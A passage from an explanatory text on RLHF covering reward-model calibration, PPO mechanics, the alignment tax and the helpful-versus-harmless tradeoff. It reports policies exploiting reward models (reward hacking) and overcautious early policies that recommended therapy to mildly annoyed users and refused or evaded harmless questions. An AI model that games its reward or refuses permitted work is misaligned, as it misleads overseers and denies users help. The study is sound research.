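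The paper's appendix reports some exceptions. Adding the red-teaming data to the helpfulness data made the trends less regular, probably because the two are so different. Accuracy was even less regular on the summarisation comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. It changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. Bai and colleagues wonder whether this is related to the summaries having come from a 6-billion-parameter model. If so, the scaling of a reward model depends partly on which model wrote the responses it scores, and a developer would need to fit a new curve for each dataset.

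For InstructGPT, OpenAI tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters and found that it could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. Using it would also have made PPO require far more compute. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies, so OpenAI used a single reward model of that size for every InstructGPT model.

### Checking the scores

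The natural first test of the reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but accuracy depends only on which of the two responses scores higher. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but pushes the implied probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, so developers need to check their size too.

A calibration check compares the preference rates a reward model predicts with labellers' actual choices on held-out pairs. For pairs whose scores differ by about 1, the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that labellers will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If they choose it 80% of the time, the model is underconfident, and if they choose it 65% of the time, it is overconfident. Repeating this for other score gaps gives a curve to compare with the predicted one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained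 only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

When scores are calibrated, a developer can convert score differences into the more familiar Elo points. One extra point of score multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72, while 400 Elo points multiply them by 10. One point of score therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. For example, the 57% preference for Anthropic's best RLHF model over professional writers corresponds to odds of 1.33 to 1, a score gap of 0.28, or 49 Elo points.

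Bai and colleagues used the conversion to predict how much crowdworkers would prefer successive versions of a policy, and the predictions turned out far too high. They give three reasons:

- During training, the policy wrote only one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the models under comparison wrote every turn. This difference in the conversations accounted for a significant part of the error.
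- Gaps may not add up as the Bradley-Terry rule requires. Two steps of 2 points each should add up to a 98% win rate, but real people are unlikely to be that consistent.
- Policies can learn to write responses that the reward model overrates.

Good calibration on held-out data is therefore evidence of good calibration on similar responses, but much weaker evidence of good calibration on the responses a policy will write after training against the reward model.

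### An independent test

A reward model that accurately predicts crowdworkers' choices can still favor worse responses if the crowdworkers did. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested theirs on the HHH evaluation, a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their model chose the better response 86% of the time, while another team had reported an average human score of 75%.

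The reward model's few confident mistakes all involved failures of honesty. In the worst one, it strongly preferred a false answer to a question about how the US presidential election works. In that answer, the assistant claims to have looked it up and fluently explains that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. In the better response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search.

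Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model misjudged the false answer because a person had written it, whereas all the model's human-feedback training had been on text from models. The way they collected the labels may also have contributed. Workers who don't check facts will tend to reward an answer that sounds knowledgeable, and they have little reason to prefer one that admits ignorance, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

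An overall score of 86% would not have revealed the pattern. A developer should read the pairs on which the reward model is most confidently wrong, because the model will reward a policy for producing more text of that kind. Tests for particular faults also help. Bai and colleagues ran their reward model on an outside set of conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and it gave clearly lower scores to the replies that people had marked as harmful.

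### Why better responses are harder to rank

Anthropic's final reward model was trained on all three tranches, but it ranked held-out comparisons less accurately as the responses improved. Its accuracy was 74% on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data. Accuracy also fell within a dataset when Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold and then raised that threshold.

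The reward model's accuracy declines partly because good responses are more alike. A pair from the context-distilled model might contain a clear explanation of the Moon landing and a confused one. In the online tranche, both are probably clear, and the labeller has to decide whether a six-year-old would rather hear about the rocket or the footprints. People will split more evenly on that choice. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a perfect reward model would be 74% accurate if every pair had a true gap of 1.05 points, but only 67% accurate if the gap were 0.71. The smaller gap between responses could therefore, in principle, account for the whole decline.

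Bai and colleagues think other factors also contribute. Judging sophisticated answers may take more ability, just as it takes a better chess player to judge a grandmaster's move. Excellent responses are also rare in the training data, so the model has fewer examples to learn from. Rejection sampling probably adds to the difficulty because it filters out responses that an earlier reward model scored low, so the surviving pairs differ less in the qualities that model had learned to recognise.

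A developer therefore can't compare two reward models by their accuracy on different datasets, because a score of 67% on hard pairs may reflect a better reward model than 74% on easy ones. It also follows that accuracy will be lowest on the high-quality responses that a well-trained policy produces, which is why Anthropic continually collected new comparisons from its latest policies.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

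Developers can download a reward model instead of training their own, and several public benchmarks rank these models by accuracy. There is only weak evidence that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy, so the top-ranked model may not be the best choice.

RewardBench, published in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports more encouraging results for best-of-n sampling, a simpler use of reward models. Reward models that scored higher on its own tests were better at picking out good answers to coding and maths problems.

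Malik and colleagues tested both uses with RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, following exact instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response highest out of four, so guessing gets 25% instead of the usual 50%. About 70% of the prompts came from real users' unpublished conversations, which reduces the risk that developers had already trained on them. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

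In a best-of-n experiment, one language model wrote 16 answers to each of a range of standard test questions, and 113 reward models each chose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same starting model with PPO, and the relationship mostly disappeared. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on the same preference data with DPO, which uses comparisons without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Poor reward models led to poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to roughly the level of the DPO version, and the best of them slightly beyond it. This agrees with OpenAI's preliminary finding that a larger reward model with a potentially lower loss didn't produce a better policy.

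Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in PPO. They had either been built from a different model from the one being trained, or been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained the starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, poorly, although the two 8B models come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap, and other benchmarks were no better at predicting it.

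This complicates OpenAI's earlier observation that a reward model's starting weights hardly matter. Ouyang and colleagues were choosing among versions of GPT-3, for use with GPT-3 policies. Malik and colleagues had a much wider range of base models, and found that for some skills the base model mattered more than the preference data. In maths, for example, reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at maths, beat models ten times larger.

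Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain theoretically why accuracy isn't enough. If a reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy currently writes, reinforcement learning gets a very weak training signal. They prove that when the scores of the starting model's responses have low variance, both the reward model's score and the true quality improve slowly. Accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a reward model can rank every response correctly while giving them scores that barely differ.

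Suppose the policy gives two answers to the moon prompt equally often. A reward model that scores them 1.00 and 1.02 ranks them correctly, but it pushes the policy towards the better answer only a fiftieth as hard as one that scores them 1 and 2. A developer could multiply all the scores by 50, but this would also magnify the differences between other responses, including any that the reward model gets wrong. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates brilliant answers from good ones very well may give nearly identical scores to everything a weak policy writes. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that different starting models can need different reward models, and that no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can identify the best one for every starting model.

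The theory also implies that calibration can slow learning. If labellers can barely choose between two responses, a calibrated reward model must give both similar scores, so the policy will learn slowly from that pair. This will happen more often as the policy improves and its responses become more alike.

Best-of-n avoids much of the difficulty because it depends only on which of the 16 responses scores highest, not on the margin, and the language model never changes. Picking the top response is very close to what a four-way accuracy test measures, so the high correlation isn't surprising. PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and it moves the policy towards responses the starting model would rarely have written.

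Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than downloading the model itself, and applying it to one's own base model and prompts. They tested only 17 reward models with PPO, all on one fairly small policy, so the exact range in which accuracy stops mattering may differ in other setups. A developer can still use accuracy to rule out bad candidates with little compute, but choosing among the rest seems to require training a policy against each and having people, or some other independent judge, compare the results.

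## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Once the reward model is ready, the policy can be trained without any more labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained each InstructGPT model on about 256,000 of its own responses to 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

### One training step

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts. An InstructGPT batch had 512.
2. The policy writes a response to each prompt, one token at a time. It samples from its own probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest token, so it sometimes tries an unusual opening.
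3. The reward model gives each complete response one score, at its last token.
4. The program subtracts a KL penalty, which is larger the more probable the policy has made the response compared with the starting model.
5. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between the reward the policy actually gets and this prediction is the advantage.
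6. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the policy's whole response to the moon prompt is "Three astronauts flew" and the reward model scores it 1.5. The penalty for each token is β × ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability), with β = 0.02 as in InstructGPT. The value model's predictions here are invented.

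| Token | Starting model | Policy | Reward after penalty | Predicted reward before the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10% | 20% | −0.014 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| astronauts | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.1 | 0.40 |
| flew | 80% | 90% | 1.498 | 1.3 | 0.20 |

For "Three", the rewards from that token onwards add up to 1.48. The value model predicted 1.0, so the advantage is 0.48. A token that the policy has made less probable gets a small bonus instead of a penalty. The sum of the logarithms over a response, averaged over many responses, equals the KL divergence, which is never negative.

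### Why the policy needs a value model

A simpler algorithm could reinforce every token in proportion to the final reward. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that this method is correct on average but very noisy, because one response's reward depends on many random choices. A reward of 1.5 is also a good result only if the policy usually gets less on that prompt, so the algorithm compares the reward with the value model's prediction.

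Some noise remains, because the advantage of "Three" still depends on everything the policy happened to write after it. The developer can reduce this by looking only one token ahead. Writing r for a token's reward and V for the value model's prediction, the one-step estimate at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

For "Three" this is −0.014 + 1.1 − 1.0, or about 0.09. This estimate is less noisy, but it relies on the value model being right. Generalised Advantage Estimation (GAE) blends the two approaches:

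Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the full estimate in the table. Both 2022 papers leave out the usual discount on later rewards. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) uses a λ of 0.95, which would give "Three" an advantage of 0.45.

The value model learns during the same run from the rewards that responses receive. Ouyang and colleagues started it from a copy of the reward model, as did Huang and colleagues, so its initial weights already contain some information about what makes a response score well.

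### The clipped update

Generating responses is slow, so developers like to take several updates from each batch. But after the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, and the advantages become less reliable as it moves. PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017, deals with this by maximising, for each token,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

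Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. Both 2022 papers set ε to 0.2.

Suppose "Three" had a probability of 20% when the policy wrote it and now has 30%, so ρ is 1.5. If its advantage is +0.5, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. PPO uses the smaller, 0.6. Raising the token's probability further wouldn't change that value, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient.

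If the advantage were −0.5, the unclipped term would be −0.75 and the clipped term −0.6. The unclipped term is now the smaller one, and it still depends on ρ, so PPO keeps pushing the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to go further in a direction that has already improved the objective, but lets the policy correct a move in the wrong direction.

Clipping only compares the policy with its own recent version. InstructGPT's 256,000 responses made 500 batches, and small moves can add up over that many. The KL penalty is meant to limit the policy's total distance from the starting model.

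### Anthropic's objective

Bai and colleagues write the total reward as

r_total = r_PM − λ_KL × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where r_PM is the reward model's score and λ_KL is 0.001. (It has nothing to do with the λ in GAE.) At 100 nats, more than their policies typically reached, the penalty removes 0.1 points, or about 17 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought so small a penalty probably made very little difference for most of training and might be wholly unnecessary.

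Other developers have used much larger coefficients, such as 0.04 in the standard runs of *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF.

| Source | KL coefficient | Points removed at 10 nats | Points removed at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| *A Long Way to Go* | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |

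The comparison is rough, because a point means the same thing in two reward models only if both are well calibrated.

Even with the larger coefficients, the policy would change drastically if training continued to the optimum. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. If the starting model writes responses A and B equally often and A scores one point higher, the optimal policy favours A by exp(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, A gets 73%, which is also how often labellers prefer A under the Bradley-Terry rule. With β = 0.02, the odds are e⁵⁰ to 1, and B effectively disappears. Developers stop training long before the optimum, so the learning rate and the number of updates probably limit the policy's change at least as much as the penalty does.

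The penalty still seems to matter at OpenAI's scale. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor when its coefficient, β, was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. Testing whether the penalty also prevents over-optimisation takes a separate experiment.

### OpenAI's objective and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues apply the KL penalty token by token, as in the worked example, and add a second term:

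objective = average over responses of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average over pretraining text of [ln π(text)]

The second term, weighted by γ, rewards the policy for continuing to predict pretraining text well. The method with this term is called PPO-ptx and uses a γ of 27.8. Setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means a PPO-ptx model unless otherwise specified.

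They added the term because plain PPO made the models worse at several public benchmarks. Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler fix, didn't work. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP, still didn't fully recover. Both scores recovered fully when γ was 20 or more.

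The likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts. If no customer asks for an answer in SQuAD's format, the policy can forget that format without increasing the penalty. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material, so training on it preserves skills that the prompts don't exercise.

### The main choices

The two teams' settings show how much freedom the method leaves.

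| Setting | Bai and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 137,000 from the static dataset, 369,000 model-written | 31,000 from customers |
| Reward model | Up to 52 billion parameters | 6 billion |
| Passes over each batch | 1, 2 or 4 | 1, in 8 parts |
| Longest response | 128 tokens (32 in some experiments) | 1,000 tokens |
| Learning rate | 1% of the pretraining rate | Constant after a short warm-up |
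| Pretraining mix | None | 8 pretraining examples per response |

**Prompts.** The policy is trained only on the prompts it is given, so customers' real requests are the obvious choice for a commercial product. Anthropic had no such supply, so Bai and colleagues showed a large language model about ten good human-written queries at a time and had it write more. The policy learned about as efficiently from these as from crowdworkers' prompts, so they combined the two for variety. Model-written prompts cost almost nothing, but the model that writes them limits their variety.

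Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder for a policy to exploit. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward and value models for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. The smaller models needed less compute, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model had been unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. Using the same pair throughout also made policies of different sizes easier to compare.

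Both teams used the raw reward-model score as the reward. Bai and colleagues admit that there is no good reason for this beyond precedent, and think that penalising bad responses more heavily might improve the policy's worst behaviour.

OpenAI tried batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and 512 got the best human ratings. Bai and colleagues found that more passes over the same batch usually made training more stable, and they used four passes for their final models. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that sampling several responses to each prompt generally improved the final policy, but the benefit soon levelled off.

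Mixing in eight pretraining examples per response doubled the training time. With only four, the policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. With 32, early human ratings looked better, but training took several times as long.

### What it costs to run

PPO usually needs four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value model. As a rule of thumb, a trained parameter takes about 16 bytes and a frozen one takes 2, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each parameter it trains.

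Training the largest InstructGPT policy therefore needed about 2.9 terabytes of memory for the two models being trained (175 billion and 6 billion parameters) and another 0.4 terabytes for the two frozen ones. If the reward and value models had also had 175 billion parameters, the total would have been about 6.3 terabytes instead of 3.3. Memory can be tight even at a much smaller scale. Huang and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips and still moved the frozen models into ordinary computer memory.

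The policy also has to generate text throughout training, unlike in SFT, where the responses already exist. A model can score an existing 128-token response in one pass by processing all its tokens in parallel. Writing that response takes 128 sequential passes, because each token depends on the ones before it.

RLHF used far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9, and the final PPO-ptx run took 60, or 1.6% of pretraining. These figures exclude labellers' wages and failed experiments.

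### What labellers gained

OpenAI's best-known result is that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, RLHF improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did.

The small model had also learned from demonstrations, so this doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. A better measure is how often labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size, which was 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that is a gap of one point, or roughly 175 Elo points. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

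### The alignment tax, and sometimes a bonus

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter models got worse on several benchmarks after this training. The scores below are for prompts that included worked examples, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
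| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading, with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining mix recovered most of the losses and had little effect on labellers' preferences, but it reduced the gains on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This may be because training on internet text brings back some of its mistakes along with the lost skills. The smallest GPT-3 model gave true and informative answers 19% of the time, compared with 52% after plain PPO and 29% after PPO-ptx. At 175 billion parameters, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, 75% against 69%.

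Bai and colleagues used no pretraining mix and found a different pattern. On average across benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and question answering, RLHF badly hurt their small models. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it improved scores when the prompt contained no examples and left them about the same when it did. They call the improvement an alignment bonus. The large models failed to improve on only one of the individual benchmarks, TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. In programming, RLHF also hurt small models and modestly improved large ones.

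Model size alone can't explain why the two papers' results differ, because OpenAI's largest model was bigger than Anthropic's and still lost performance. The choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference, since Anthropic didn't test translation or use either of the reading tests on which OpenAI's models lost most. But both teams used HellaSwag, and OpenAI's SFT model already showed the loss on that benchmark. The demonstrations may therefore have caused it, and Anthropic had no demonstration stage. This evidence is only suggestive, because the SFT model in the table isn't the one from which OpenAI started PPO.

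Small models may lose more performance because they forget old skills more easily during fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between small policies and comparisons of a much larger model's responses may also have contributed. They advise against using small models alone to judge how much alignment training harms performance.

### Narrower output

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses more alike. The usual measure is entropy, the sum over possible outputs of −p ln p, where p is the probability of each output. If the policy splits its probability evenly between two answers to the moon prompt, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 90/10 it is 0.33, and at 99/1 it is 0.06. When β is small, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so optimizing the objective lowers entropy.

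The effect was strong enough to interfere with some of Anthropic's tests. The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the models before RLHF to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so Bai and colleagues had too little signal to measure gender bias that way. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar problem. With more RLHF steps, its models tended to put all their probability on either male or female pronouns.

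Two more recent studies found that entropy fell steadily during training. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured the entropy of the first token, which was much lower on high-reward examples than on low-reward ones. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), creative writing and role-play kept notably more entropy than maths, coding and logic.

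A narrow policy is no problem for arithmetic, where one good answer is enough. It matters more for brainstorming and open-ended writing, which together made up 57% of the customer prompts in OpenAI's dataset.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, however. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly their 175-billion-parameter models split probability between two sentences that differ only in a pronoun. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit.

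| Model | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.74 |
| SFT | 0.50 |
| PPO | 0.62 |
| PPO-ptx | 0.74 |

On this test, the SFT model made the least varied choices, and the model with the pretraining mix matched GPT-3. A choice between two fixed sentences isn't the same as variety in free writing, but the result suggests that a developer worried about diversity should check the SFT model first.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for exploring different token choices, and *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy while keeping quality above a minimum. Both papers report more varied output than RLHF at comparable quality, but these results come from the researchers who proposed the methods.

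### Signs of a failing run

A rising reward is weak evidence that training is going well, because the policy may have found text that the reward model overrates. Zheng and colleagues found three other measurements more informative about stability:

- the KL divergence from the SFT model
- the length of the responses
- their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds each token on average.

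Huang and colleagues openly reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds for each size. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. These runs did better on the training objective, with higher total reward even after the KL penalty, but their policies had started running words together without spaces. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, their summaries beat human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

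The reward model probably caused much of the problem. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models agreed on 77%. Because of instability, Bai and colleagues also cut some runs short and left a 3-billion-parameter coding model out of their results.

Growing response length is another warning sign. In *A Long Way to Go*, a policy trained on StackExchange-style questions tended to write without stopping. Huang and colleagues guard against this by giving a score of −1 to any response that doesn't end within the length limit. This works only if ordinary responses score above −1, so they first shift the scores to make human-written summaries average zero. If ordinary responses scored around −5, the same rule would reward the policy for never finishing.

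Length can also make a healthy run look better than it is. Huang and colleagues' PPO models wrote longer summaries than their SFT models, and GPT-3.5 preferred PPO summaries more often the longer they were. PPO still won among summaries of similar length, so length didn't fully explain the preference. Repetition is easier to spot by reading the outputs. Some of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to almost every sensitive question.

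A single setting can make training fail. When OpenAI trained its two smaller models without the pretraining mix, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. *A Long Way to Go* found that the KL coefficient and the batch size mattered most for stability. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, lists eleven stabilising tricks, such as freezing the policy at first to give the value model time to learn.

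Bugs can do as much damage as bad settings. Many training programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad the empty space after it. Huang and colleagues advise against this, because a program that ignores the padding will also ignore the end marker, and the model will never learn to stop. They also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token slightly different probabilities each time, so PPO's ratio is no longer 1 before the first update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

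With these details in place, the reproduction largely worked. Larger models produced better summaries, and GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three stages and every model size, without tuning it. The failed 1-billion-parameter runs differed from the others of that size only in their random seed, so a developer who tests a setting with a single run could easily misjudge it.

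## Training one model to be both helpful and harmless

The most helpful answer to the moon prompt is also harmless, but the two goals conflict when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, because a narrowly helpful answer would give a method and a harmless one would withhold it. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a single reward model on both sets and a single policy against that reward model. Some early policies recommended therapy to users who were only mildly annoyed, but the approach eventually worked fairly well.

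### The conflict in the reward model

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the helpfulness share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then tested every reward model on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons scored far below 50% on the other kind. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models must have learned a relevant preference that was the reverse of the correct one. Suppose response A to the wifi request names a hacking app and response B is "I can't answer that". A reward model trained only on helpfulness learns to prefer attempts to refusals, so it scores A higher, but the correct choice under the harmlessness label is B. A reward model trained only on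 harmlessness makes the opposite mistake when it scores a cautious non-answer above a useful reply to an ordinary question.

A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data can learn both standards if it can tell the two kinds of request apart. Bai and colleagues suggest that their models did roughly this, first classifying the conversation and then scoring the response by the matching standard. Larger models seemed better at it. Their average accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness tests stayed nearly flat across the middle mixtures and fell steeply only near the extremes, while the accuracy of smaller models peaked more distinctly. A developer with a small reward model must therefore choose the proportions more carefully.

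The researchers also tried keeping all the data and changing how much each kind counted:

L = L_helpfulness + λ × L_harmlessness

Raising λ, the weight on harmlessness comparisons, from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter reward model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy over both tests was better with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. This may be because the static dataset has a little over twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, so a λ of about 2.2 would give the two kinds equal total weight.

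Training on two tasks at once doesn't always cause this problem. Bai and colleagues also mixed their data with the summarisation comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, and large reward models lost no accuracy on either dataset. The conflict seems to be specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, whose labels sometimes reward opposite behaviour.

### The policies that recommended therapy

A reward model that handles both kinds of request can still produce a policy that favors one goal over the other. Many of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

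To find out why, Bai and colleagues split the reward model's scores by type of prompt. For each type, they compared the policy's average score on held-out prompts during training with the distribution of scores in the comparison data. The policy's score reached the upper tail of the harmlessness data on red-teaming prompts, where people try to provoke harmful responses, but stayed well inside the normal range on helpfulness prompts. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness, pushing its score beyond the range the data supported, while still under-optimising helpfulness. This check requires no new labels, and a single average over all prompts could easily have hidden the problem.

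The policy probably learned harmlessness faster than helpfulness because harmlessness is easier to learn. The policy only has to recognise a harmful request and can then give the same refusal every time, such as "I can't answer that", whereas a helpful answer has to fit the particular request.

A made-up example shows how refusals can then spread to harmless questions. Suppose the policy can't yet distinguish harmful requests from ones that merely sound sensitive. Refusing gains 3 points of reward on a harmful request and loses 1 point on a harmless one. If half of the requests are harmful, refusing all of them gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point on average. If only a fifth are harmful, it loses 0.2 points on average. Refusing all of them therefore increases the average reward whenever more than a quarter are harmful.

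Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. In the example, refusing every request would then no longer increase the policy's reward, but the policy still wouldn't learn what to write instead of a refusal. Their final model was still sometimes evasive. When asked "Who is the most beautiful person?", it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on the matter. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it again said it had no opinion, but then described US law and public attitudes. By changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers could produce models that avoided almost every sensitive topic or that almost always engaged.

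### What the red-teamers chose

The researchers traced much of the problem to having red-teaming workers pick the more harmful response. Each conversation continued from that response, so workers could push the model as far into harmful behaviour as possible, which suited Anthropic's other research on the subject. The comparisons were still usable because the response a worker didn't pick was treated as the preferred one.

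But those preferred responses were often just less bad. A third reply to the wifi request, response C, might explain that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and suggest asking for the password. The comparisons will contain many pairs in which a refusal like B beats a harmful answer like A, but few in which C beats B. A worker looking for the more harmful response has little reason to pick either B or C, and Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences. The reward model therefore has little evidence that C is better than B. The conversations also grew steadily more harmful, so after the first turn the data hardly ever showed a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

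Bai and colleagues wanted responses like C. They informally call an assistant that writes such responses a "hostage negotiator", because it might even try to talk the user out of the plan. Collecting more comparisons under the same instructions wouldn't have produced this kind of assistant, because once a flat refusal counts as the least harmful response, there is almost nothing left to improve.

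The researchers proposed asking red-teamers to choose the best response instead. But in early versions of the experiment, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response, and some found this confusing and labelled pairs the wrong way round. The researchers expected to need clearer instructions.

### How people rated the finished models

For the main human evaluation, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once. Each model wrote one response per turn, and the worker chose between them. The researchers converted these choices into separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

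Policies trained only on helpfulness were far easier to red-team than those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The combined policies were much less harmful and still very helpful, but workers preferred the helpful-only ones when they judged helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues attribute part of this gap to how they collected the red-teaming labels, but they expect some tension between the two goals to remain, with caution slightly reducing performance.

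Workers also clearly preferred policies trained on all three tranches of comparisons (the online models) to those trained on the static dataset alone. The online models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test with two helpfulness-only policies. One used comparisons from the base tranche only, and the other used an equal mix from the base, rejection-sampling and online tranches. Both datasets had about 44,000 comparisons, and all other settings were identical. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain came from comparing better responses, not just from more labels.

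The comparison with professional writers, whom Anthropic had asked to write near-ideal conversations, is harder to interpret. For each of the writers' prompts, the researchers generated 17 responses from a model, ranked them with a reward model and used the median one, so as not to show only the model's best work. Crowdworkers preferred the online helpful-and-harmless model to the writers about 57% of the time (56% in the paper's more detailed account). They preferred the helpful-only model to the writers only 51% of the time, even though it had ranked higher on helpfulness in the main evaluation. The researchers attributed this to differences between the writers' prompts and ordinary crowdworker conversations.

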